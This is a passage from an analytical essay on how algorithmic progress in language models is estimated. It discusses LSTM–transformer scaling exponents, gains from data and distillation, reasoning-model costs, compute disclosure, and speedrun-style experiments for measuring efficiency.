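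Over such distances, a tiny error in an exponent has a large effect. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067, its gap to the transformer would grow only half as much over five orders of magnitude of compute. That would change the total by about as much as the paper's revision did. But the gain would be constant only if the LSTM's exponent were 0.093, so the evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better than the evidence for any particular total.

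Using a single-layer LSTM could exaggerate the growth. In the experiments, the transformers got deeper as they got wider, but the LSTMs only got wider. The largest LSTM was 384 units wide and had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters were in the table that represents the vocabulary, and only about 1.2 million were in the LSTM layer itself. Gundlach and colleagues report that two-layer LSTMs did worse at both the smallest and the largest size they tested, and had a lower exponent. They also removed dropout, a technique for reducing overfitting, because it hurt the LSTM's performance on this much text. Their baseline seems fair for small models, but they did not show that a single layer would still be best with a million times more compute.

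Better tuning might also help the LSTM. The transformer's exponent agrees with the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found using the same tokenizer, but very little published work on scaling LSTMs is available for comparison. According to the first version of the paper, a thorough search for better settings could narrow the measured gap or even change how it scales.

The assumed floor of 1.9 is a smaller problem. Published estimates for similar web text run from about 1.7 to 2.0, and Gundlach and colleagues got values near 1.9 when they fitted a floor to each kind of model. How fast the gain grows depends on the ratio of the two exponents, and a wrong floor shifts both exponents in the same direction. If both lines cover the same range of losses, the ratio does not change.

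### Methods the experiments left out

Mixture-of-experts models may gain much more than the assumed 2×. Forethought cites one study that estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates are badly inconsistent, because both studies find that the gain grows with scale, yet the larger gain is at a hundredth of the compute. Even the lower estimate, used in place of 2×, would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360× to about 11,800×. If the gain does grow with scale, the example of zero progress against ordinary transformers would also no longer hold, because the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over them would keep increasing with compute.

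Critics have also listed dozens of newer methods that the experiments omit, such as the Muon optimizer and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory needed for long texts. Gundlach replied that these are important but fall outside the period the paper covers, 2012 to 2023. This is a good defence of the historical reconstruction, but it also means that the small gains from older components are weak evidence of the present pace of progress.

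One figure suggests that progress at small scales has been fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs contributed nothing to this gain. Faster chips can also reduce training time, and some of the improvement may come from better data. But even if these explained a factor of 50, the remaining 14× would be several times the gain that the ablations found for changes since 2017.

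### If compute growth slows

Forecasters who expect compute to grow more slowly have the most need to know how much of past progress depended on scale. Using the first version's figures, Forethought compares a total gain of 21,400× from 2017 to 2025, when compute was growing, with a gain of 155× for training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These gains correspond to doubling times of about 7 and 13 months, or roughly 3.5× and 1.9× a year. Even the slower rate comes mostly from the switch to transformers, which was a one-time change.

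The fitted exponents show how much two forecasts can differ when they start from the same history. The two right-hand columns of this table give the yearly growth of effective compute, measured against an LSTM. One assumes that efficiency keeps growing 1.73× a year regardless of compute growth, and the other assumes that all of this efficiency growth comes from the transformer's increasing advantage.

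| Growth of actual compute per year | Steady algorithmic progress | Only scale-dependent gains |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 7.1× | 7.1× |
| 2× | 3.5× | 2.6× |
| No growth | 1.7× | 1× |

The two forecasts agree as long as compute keeps growing at its past rate, so the historical trend does not distinguish between them. If compute stops growing, they differ by a factor of about 15 after five years.

Slower compute growth could also make new methods harder to find. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that matter most at scale also take the most compute to discover and validate. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in the smallest runs, and a method that is worse in small runs but better in large ones would be easy to discard. According to a reply in the discussion of that piece, careful experiments could still predict such a gain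 if it changes regularly with scale. Training small models of several sizes would reveal a better scaling exponent, as it did for the transformer, but only after someone had thought to test the method.

If algorithmic gains depend on scale, a regulatory limit on training compute would stay effective for longer than steady progress of 3× a year suggests, because part of the measured progress would not help models below the limit. But Forethought argues that if compute keeps growing, efforts to suppress the discovery of new algorithms will probably fail, since even a poor implementation of a method that favours scale eventually beats the old one by a wide margin.

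An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows what the extreme case would mean for AI systems that improve their own algorithms. In the usual model, capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

C = A × T

Any improvement in algorithms raises capability, even if compute never grows. In the alternative, algorithms help only up to a limit set by compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

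If training compute (T) is 100 and algorithmic quality (A) is 1,000, capability (C) is 100 × 100, or 10,000. Making the algorithms ten times better leaves capability unchanged, but doubling compute raises it to 40,000. A researcher who used the usual model to calculate efficiency as C/T would see it double from 100 to 200 and count this as algorithmic progress, even though A had not changed. If AI systems automated research in such a world, their discoveries would stop raising capability until developers built more computing capacity.

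Cunningham and colleagues say that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. That claim is too strong, because the result depends heavily on one kind of LSTM at very small scales. But if gains depend even moderately on the scale of training, a forecast of fast progress without more compute would be much less secure.

They also argue that the past might be a poor guide. Developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they expected compute to keep growing and had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, developers or their AI systems could look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. The historical record provides little evidence of how productive that search would be, because the leading developers' compute grew rapidly throughout the period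 it covers.

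## Better data, distillation and post-training inside the measured rate

The time trend in the regression by Ho and colleagues is a remainder. It includes every unrecorded change that lowered perplexity, algorithmic or not, such as cleaner training text. Growth accounting and same-score comparisons leave a remainder too. When researchers apply these methods to benchmark scores, the remainder can also include gains from text written by other models, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer.

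The remainder looks too large to come from architectures and optimizers alone. In the Epoch AI survey, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10× a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture-of-experts design and newer versions of attention and positional encoding, but Ho doubts that these changes could explain a millionfold gain. The transformer's advantage over older architectures can't explain it either, since both models are transformers.

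### The case for better data

Ho suggests two other explanations, better data and innovations whose gains grow with the scale of training, and thinks both are important. Ho credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for the data explanation. In 2025, Millidge proposed that forecasters split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic".

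Millidge thinks few purely algorithmic changes have had a large effect in recent years. The main exception is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which depends on having suitable tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, yet perform vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Developers also pay heavily for data, and two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year. The effect of better data is easy to miss because developers usually improve their data and increase their compute at the same time. Nobody released a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data, which would have shown the difference.

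The argument is plausible, but it doesn't give a rate. Qwen3's dataset was also much larger than Llama 2's, so some of its advantage comes from compute. High spending shows that developers value better data, but it doesn't show how much compute that data saves them. Millidge admits to arguing from experience rather than detailed evidence.

Better data also affects some estimates more than others. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests that it mostly improves benchmark scores and practical usefulness, not perplexity. Perplexity does fall a lot when the new training text resembles the test text, as adding Wikipedia showed. But Millidge's argument mainly concerns data that developers choose to improve particular skills, so it applies best to estimates that use benchmarks.

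### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Millidge suggested testing this directly by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, published an experiment of this kind in 2026. It used one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The datasets range from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a collection of web text chosen by a classifier trained to pick out text that improves models.

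The team trained models with five amounts of compute, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and varied the model size at each amount to find the best split between parameters and data. All the models used GPT-2's tokenizer and the same context length. The team used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on one fixed text would have favoured whichever dataset resembled it.

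To calculate a compute saving, they took the older version's score at a given level of compute and found the least compute the newer version needed to reach the same score. For example, if the old dataset gives a score of 40% at 10¹⁹ FLOP and the new one gives 40% at 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the saving is 12-fold.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total compute saving | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45× to 1.57×) |
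| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19× to 1.29×) |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× (1.49× to 1.65×) |

The team also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and fitted this equation to the scores:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

It explained 88% of the variance, so a better recipe added roughly the same number of points regardless of the dataset, and a better dataset helped most recipes about equally. The team concluded that the two sources of progress are mostly independent.

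That conclusion is a little too strong. Each combination was trained only once, so the remaining 12% mixes random noise with real interactions. If datasets account for most of the 88%, an interaction within the 12% could still be fairly large compared with the recipe's effect.

The savings in compute do not multiply. If they did, the combined saving would be 44× (12.0 × 3.7), but it was only about 15×. Once a developer has the 2025 dataset, the 2025 recipe seems to save only another factor of 1.25. This may be because a model trained on the new dataset reaches the old score with less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and newer recipes may help less in such small runs.

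The recipe's 3.7× is close to the 2.7× that Gundlach and colleagues found for changes to the transformer since 2017. Even the combined 15× is far below the 729× that six years of progress at 3× a year would give. The experiment therefore supports Millidge on the relative importance of data, but it does not account for the rates in the historical estimates.

The experiment's small scale could bias the result in either direction. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so the old dataset was just large enough. A run on 10 trillion tokens would have to repeat it more than 1,000 times, so newer, larger datasets would probably have a much greater advantage. On the other hand, the team suspects that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have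 enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Much of the work on recipes has also gone into keeping very large runs stable and reducing the compute needed for long contexts, and this experiment could not measure those improvements.

The choice of benchmarks clearly affected the result. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The team explains that such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The order might well have been different on a programming test. Filtered web text probably has an advantage on these ten benchmarks, which would inflate the gain from recent datasets. But the datasets leave out paid expert work and most synthetic text, which are central to Millidge's argument, so the 12-fold gain may be too low for commercial developers.

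Byrnes guesses at a similar balance. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73. The original cost around $43,000, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes guesses that 6× of this came from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from software that uses the hardware better, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, and together they give 40×, or 1.7× a year.

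Recipes can improve a lot even when the data stay the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as quickly as possible. METR (2026) calculated a total speed-up of 31×, of which ideas imported from elsewhere contributed 6.7×, adapted ideas 3.0× and new ideas 1.6×. Some of these improvements only make the chips work faster, so the reduction in operations must be smaller than 31×. But these results make it unlikely that 3.7× is close to the limit of what better recipes can do.

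### Distillation and the missing teacher

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). These outputs may be the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, or text it has written. Researchers usually count only the student's own training when they record its training compute. Ho's survey gives DistilBERT as an early example. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold saving if only DistilBERT's own training is counted, but including BERT's training makes the total about 3% more than for BERT alone.

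Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, wrote down the full cost. With the standard approximation of two operations per parameter for each token a model reads, it is

compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from, and D_T is the number the teacher was trained on. The terms are, in order, the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher to produce the student's targets, and to train the teacher. A developer that already has the teacher can ignore the last term, and one that has also stored the teacher's outputs can ignore the middle term too.

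In tests with student and teacher models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, distillation from an existing teacher gives a lower loss than ordinary training for the same compute, up to a limit that rises with the student's size. But if the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gives a lower loss. At least for predicting text, distillation saves compute only if the total leaves out the teacher's training or spreads it over other uses.

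The Minitron models show how much the accounting matters. Nvidia made them by pruning a model with 15 billion parameters, which means removing the less useful parts of the network, and then retraining what was left. According to *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), training from scratch takes 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per step for the 15-billion-parameter model, 2.5 × 10¹⁷ for one with 8 billion and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for one with 4 billion. Pruning and retraining takes 40 times fewer tokens for each of the smaller models. The costs below are in units of 10¹⁷ FLOP per step of the original training:

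| Models whose training counts | All trained from scratch | Small models pruned and retrained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion model only | 1.2 | 0.03 | 40× cheaper |
| All three models | 8.1 | 4.49 | 1.8× cheaper |
| 4-billion model, plus the parent if pruned | 1.2 | 4.43 | 3.7× more expensive |

The 40× and 1.8× figures both appear in the paper, but neither includes the compute used to run the large model as a teacher during retraining. Including that compute could more than double the 0.03 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

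This omission affects at least one published result. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports that, among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold in about two years. The trend ends with the 4-billion-parameter Minitron, whose compute is calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens for the small model alone. By the figures above, training its parent took about 150 times as much compute, and including that would turn the 50-fold fall into a threefold rise. Counting all of the parent's training toward one small model is excessive, since Nvidia didn't train the parent only to make Minitron, but the 50-fold fall clearly reflects more than better training methods.

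*Small LLMs* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 200 billion tokens, pruned to 4 billion parameters and retrained on 10 billion more tokens. The pruned model averaged 63.3% on eight benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a model of the same size trained from scratch on 30 billion tokens. By the usual formula, retraining took 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and training from scratch took 7.2 × 10²⁰, so retraining gave a higher score with a third of the compute. Including the training of the original 8-billion-parameter model, the pruned model took about 14 times as much compute as the one trained from scratch.

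Leaving out teacher compute makes the yearly rate too high only if the missing share has grown over time, as it would have if distillation has become more common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models from its main analysis for this reason. Scher points out that its results were similar when it included them. That is mildly reassuring, but developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remained in the sample that was meant to exclude them. Ho notes that studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress, and isn't convinced that better data and distillation are enough to explain it.

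### Reasoning models and the cost of each answer

Post-training can greatly improve capability for little extra training compute. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated this gain for OpenAI's o1, which they treated as GPT-4o with reasoning training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Estimates for other benchmarks and for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. Ho and Berg think the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

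Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and attributed roughly half of this gain to training and half to the longer reasoning. If the halves are on a logarithmic scale, each is worth about 3×. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended reasoning, and extended reasoning multiplied that by 10 to 20. The estimate assumes that the newer model is essentially the older one plus reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

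The 10× is also a one-off gain. Spread over three years, it would add a factor of about 2.2 a year. It varies between tasks too, as reasoning helped a lot with mathematics but made almost no difference on about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined. The curve they used may understate the gain, because newer GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute.

Other estimates for post-training are no more reliable. Ho's survey lists a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which estimated gains of 5× to 30× from individual techniques, and a figure of 3× a year that Anthropic gave without any reasoning. Neither can be checked against compute records, which rarely include post-training.

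When a model reasons at length, its training compute no longer describes what a capability costs. The total is

total compute = training compute + number of answers × compute per answer

Suppose two models with 100 billion parameters perform equally well. The older took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and writes 1,000 tokens per answer. The newer took 10²⁴ FLOP but writes 15,000 tokens per answer. At two operations per parameter per token, an answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP from the older model and 3 × 10¹⁵ from the newer one. The newer model's extra compute per answer cancels out its tenfold saving in training after about 3.2 billion answers, a number a popular chatbot could reach within days.

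A real pair of models shows the same exchange. Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model from the next generation released 7.5 months later. The newer model did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of roughly 40× a year. But it cost more to use because it wrote much longer answers at a similar price per token.

Scher counts this as progress anyway, because the cost of a single dangerous task is usually small. In one study Scher cites, a successful cyberattack program cost about $24 in model use. A critic replied that training compute used to be a good proxy for the whole cost of a capability but no longer is because of reasoning models, and that running costs matter for economically useful tasks. Both points are sound. A regulator worried about one attack can largely ignore the cost per answer, but a company serving millions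 of customers can't. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that the cost of using a given capability falls rapidly, so a comparison made at release may soon be out of date.

Even for post-training alone, the measured saving depends on how much of the teacher model's compute is counted. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* trained an 8-billion-parameter student model to raise its score on a mathematics competition from 60% to 70%. In the new method, the student writes its own solutions and the teacher grades every token. This took 8.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the student and 8.4 × 10¹⁹ for the teacher. Training the student on solutions written by a teacher would, by extrapolation, have taken 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the student and 3.4 × 10²¹ for the teacher. The new method therefore saves about 9× if the teacher's solutions already exist and about 30× if the developer has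 to generate them. Unlike with Minitron, counting more of the teacher's compute increases the measured saving.

### Matching the definition to the question

Scher distinguishes between catch-up progress and progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls, while frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods. Distillation can make catch-up much faster, but it helps less at the frontier because the leading developer has no stronger model to learn from.

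To forecast a laboratory's next model, a researcher therefore needs to know how much a developer without a better teacher can gain from improvements in data, training methods and post-training. The researcher should count all the compute that goes into the model, including reinforcement learning, synthetic data and any larger model the laboratory trained as a teacher. Pre-training compute alone can mislead. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model. Rates from small models can also mislead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that efficiency matters much more for small models than at the frontier, where it attributes 80–90% of performance to compute.

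When forecasting how soon others can copy a capability, it makes sense to leave out the teacher's training, because the follower pays only for its own training and for access to the teacher's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined DeepSeek's distillation of its reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen2.5 models. The students needed several times less pre-training compute for their scores on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics benchmark. For broad capabilities, Ho guesses that the saving is several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. Very small students also lose much of the teacher's performance. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, its 32-billion-parameter student 62.1% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8%.

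This forecast also depends on access to the teacher model. About 4 billion tokens of output can be enough to distil R1, so a leading developer that sells access to its best model may find it hard to prevent copying. If it keeps the model to itself, the catch-up rate measured from earlier models will be too high.

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 25 months to match a given model if the compute requirement fell 3× a year, but only about 9 months at Scher's 20×. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Forecasters can use that lag to predict how capabilities will spread without having compute records, but they would need those records to convert it into a rate of algorithmic progress, because a developer can also catch up by buying more chips.

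## Designs that would give more reliable estimates

Developers could correct many of the faults in these estimates by publishing figures they already have. Other faults would remain even with perfect records, because compute grows as methods improve. Separating their effects takes experiments or better statistical methods.

### Compute figures with error ranges

An ideal record would separately list the compute used for pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and any teacher model, each with an error range. Researchers could then add up the parts relevant to their question. The ranges matter because a statistical model can correct for errors in the compute figures only if researchers know how large those errors are.

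Microsoft came fairly close to this with MAI-2 Base. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that the company pre-trained the model on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, and that 80 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token. Each chip's peak speed is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision and twice that at 8-bit. Depending on the precision, and assuming the usual utilization of 30–50%, the run took between 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Microsoft could remove most of this threefold range by stating the precision and utilization, and the number of training tokens would allow a check by a second calculation. Microsoft released these details in October, before it had finished post-training, so the record would also need an update.

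Publishing figures such as compute for old models would help as much as publishing them for new ones, because a trend estimate depends on data from both the start and the end of the period. It would also reveal less to competitors. For example, the interval for GPT-4's compute estimate spans a factor of almost 1,000, and OpenAI could remove that uncertainty by publishing the actual figure.

Good compute records would stop random errors from flattening the slope and remove the need for circular estimates from benchmark scores, but they would not remove selection bias. The main drawback of publishing them is commercial. OpenAI hesitated to publish even its losses because they show competitors more clearly where it stands. Listed companies also face legal risks. thezvi points out that Anthropic was in a quiet period until 14 December after its stock-market listing, and that investors could ask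 why a newly published figure was missing from its prospectus.

### Loss on a shared text

If every developer tested its models on the same text, differences in preprocessing, stride and test material would no longer distort the trend. The first such comparison between companies came in November 2026, when Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation set.

The figure could be compared with OpenAI's only because the two companies use the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft test its model on the same private code. Suleyman called that access a special case. According to Exame, Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI and has a licence to its technology until 2032.

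Companies with different tokenizers can compare their results in bits per byte:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens)/(ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing the loss by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it into bits. Suppose one tokenizer averages 4 bytes of text per token and its model has a loss of 0.819. The model's loss is then 0.819/(0.693 × 4), or 0.295 bits per byte. Another tokenizer averages 3.8 bytes per token, and its model has a loss of 0.78, which is 0.296 bits per byte. The second model's loss per token is 5% lower, but the two models predict the text almost equally well.

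MAI-2 Base and the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol have nearly the same loss, so the ratio of their training compute would directly show the difference in efficiency. Outsiders can't calculate that ratio because OpenAI's post gives no compute figure for Sol. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's claim that pre-training MAI-2 Base was 4 to 12 times as efficient, in FLOP, as pre-training DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. Even a 4× difference equals more than a year of progress at 3× a year, so a trend line can move a lot depending on which of these two companies' models is used as a data point.

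Testing takes very little compute. Running a model with 100 billion parameters over 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than two hours on one modern chip. Anyone can test open-weight models this way, including old ones, but only the developers can test closed models they have retired.

A single shared text would still favour developers whose training data resembles it, and one made of OpenAI's code probably favours OpenAI. The shared text may also leak into training data once many companies have a copy. Using several kinds of text, written after the models finished training, would reduce both problems. Loss would still not reflect anything done after pre-training, and researchers would still need a slope to compare models whose losses differ.

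### Crossing old and new methods

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) separated the effects of better algorithms and better hardware by running old and new solvers on both old and new computers. SAT, or Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The researchers ran six solvers, three dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

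| Problems solved | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 37 to 73 (average 53) | 77 to 106 (average 94) |
| 2019 computer | 71 to 93 (average 80) | 188 to 195 (average 191) |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new computer. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Switching from old to new solvers adds 41 solved problems on the old computer and 111 on the new one, so the value of better algorithms depends on how much computing power is available. Hardware also helped some solvers far more than others. Grasp, the oldest, went from 73 solved problems on the old computer to 76 on the new one, while siege went from 37 to 93. A regression that gave algorithms and hardware one fixed contribution each would not capture either effect.

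The same design would suit language models, with training compute in place of the computer's age. The experiment described earlier crossed seven recipes with seven datasets at only one level of compute. Repeating it at several levels would show whether the gain from each recipe or dataset grows with scale. It would also remove selection bias, because the experimenter chooses the compute. Each recipe needs the same amount of tuning, or the comparison will favour whichever one the experimenter knows best.

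The obstacle is cost. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, uses a rental price of $3.44 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak at 16-bit precision, a single training run costs this much:

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 7 | $24 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 690 | $2,400 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 69,000 | $240,000 |
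| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $24 million |

Comparing two recipes at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, with ten settings for each, would cost about $53,000. Adding 10²² FLOP would raise that to about $530,000. A well-funded university group could use about 1,000 times as much compute as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which would make their extrapolation much safer. The largest commercial runs would still use about 10,000 times more compute than the group could.

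Archiving complete recipes now, including data and software versions, would make future comparisons much easier, because old methods can be hard to recover. Fichte and colleagues compared their search for old solvers' code and data to "digging through a burnt library". The source code of the solver siege seems to be lost, and another solver, BerkMin, would not run on a modern operating system. Some old solvers worked worse when compiled for 64-bit machines. Test problems were also hard to choose, because one early collection was trivial for modern solvers and many recent problems were too large for the old computer used in the study. Comparisons of language models face similar problems. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so researchers use a public imitation, and few tests suit both GPT-2 and a current model.

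Experimenters also have to decide whether to reproduce old mistakes. The developer Andrej Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with under 10 billion tokens. The original may have processed about 100 billion, so the saving looks tenfold. But OpenAI went over a smaller dataset many times, which wastes compute, and Gundlach guesses that better text of the same length would save only 2× to 4×. An experiment that reproduces the repetition would therefore measure everything developers gained, not just the gain from better text.

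### The NanoGPT speedrun as a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun is already a retraining experiment with a fixed target, and anyone can inspect the code. Contestants train a model with about 124 million parameters on eight H100 chips until its loss on held-out web text reaches 3.28. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports 82 steps and a 33-fold speed-up between May 2024 and July 2026. Keeping the data, hardware and target the same removes most of the problems with historical records.

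The series still doesn't give a steady yearly rate:

| Date | Training time | Total speed-up | Rate per year since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15× | 58× |
| July 2026 | about 82 seconds | 33× | 5× |
| October 2026, before the last record | 39.9 seconds | 68× | 5.7× |
| October 2026, after it | 6.7 seconds | 400× | 12× |

The early burst happened because the contest started with an old design. METR found that the first 20 records mostly applied or adapted existing techniques, so contestants covered several years of published research in eight months. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the 33-fold gain is about 1.65× a year. From January 2025 to July 2026, when contestants contributed more original ideas, training time fell by about 1.7× a year. The two rates may agree partly by luck, since progress was uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun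 WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell by a fifth in three months.

A single idea more than doubled the yearly rate in October 2026. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short runs of tokens. These lookups probably help a tiny model much more than a large one, which can memorise common phrases itself. Ho and colleagues excluded models that look up text from their sample, so this record might count under one approach but not the other.

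Wall-clock time is the wrong unit for algorithmic progress, because faster software can shorten a run without reducing the number of operations. In this contest the difference seems small. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record, and found that improvements other than fewer operations contributed only a factor of about 1.1. The gap was larger for a version of the contest with a 350-million-parameter model. Over longer periods, the unit matters a lot. Training time on fixed hardware has fallen roughly 700-fold since GPT-2, or 2.5× a year, but METR reports that Whitfill and Gundlach both put the yearly gain measured in FLOP at only about 1.6× to 1.7×.

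Many of the steps are also smaller than the differences caused by measurement problems. Brunborg lists a record of 176 seconds that became 179.8 seconds when the timing changed and 180.8 with a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that contestants use. The time rose by almost 3% without any change in method, while one accepted improvement saved only 0.2%. Another record came entirely from a PyTorch upgrade.

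A contestant who reports the fastest of many attempts will also sometimes be lucky. When METR (2026) had AI agents try to improve a record from March 2026, the running best scores overstated progress for every model. The gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final code. Repeated timings with fresh random seeds solve this problem, and they require little compute when a run takes less than two minutes.

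Counting training steps avoids timing noise. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a version of the contest that counts steps and lets contestants change only the optimizer and a few related settings. Prime Intellect's AI agents made about 10,000 runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. But the compute per step can increase, so the number of steps doesn't measure total compute. It would be best to record the number of operations, the number of tokens and the time for every entry.

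The speedrun's most serious limit is its small scale. Gundlach reports similar gains for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger ones for the smaller model. But Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, says some of the innovations probably won't work at larger scales. Others clearly do work in larger models. METR notes that the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted the Muon optimizer, which came from the speedrun.

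Years of tuning for one loss on one dataset will also produce tricks that help nowhere else. Organisers could measure this by regularly rerunning the record-holding recipe on different text and at a larger size, without further tuning. The part of the speed-up that remained would be a better estimate of general progress than the record.

Because the dataset is fixed, the contest leaves out gains from better data. Gundlach estimates that including these gains would raise the rate since GPT-2 from 1.6× to about 2.2× a year, though much of that estimate rests on anecdotal information about GPT-2. Karpathy's nanochat project includes them because it fixes an average score on 22 tests and lets the data change. The cost of reaching that score has fallen about 2.5× a year, according to a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes, but part of the drop comes from cheaper chips.

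Comparing the speedrun with other experiments is also a useful check. For 2019 to 2023, Gundlach's steady rate from the speedrun implies a total gain of 6.8×, but the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues predict only 2.9×. Even two fairly clean designs can therefore differ by more than a factor of two over four years. Gundlach suspects that the gap comes from tuning to the contest, tricks that don't scale, and innovations that the experiments missed.

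### Statistical corrections

Better statistics cost almost nothing, but each correction needs information that the usual dataset lacks.

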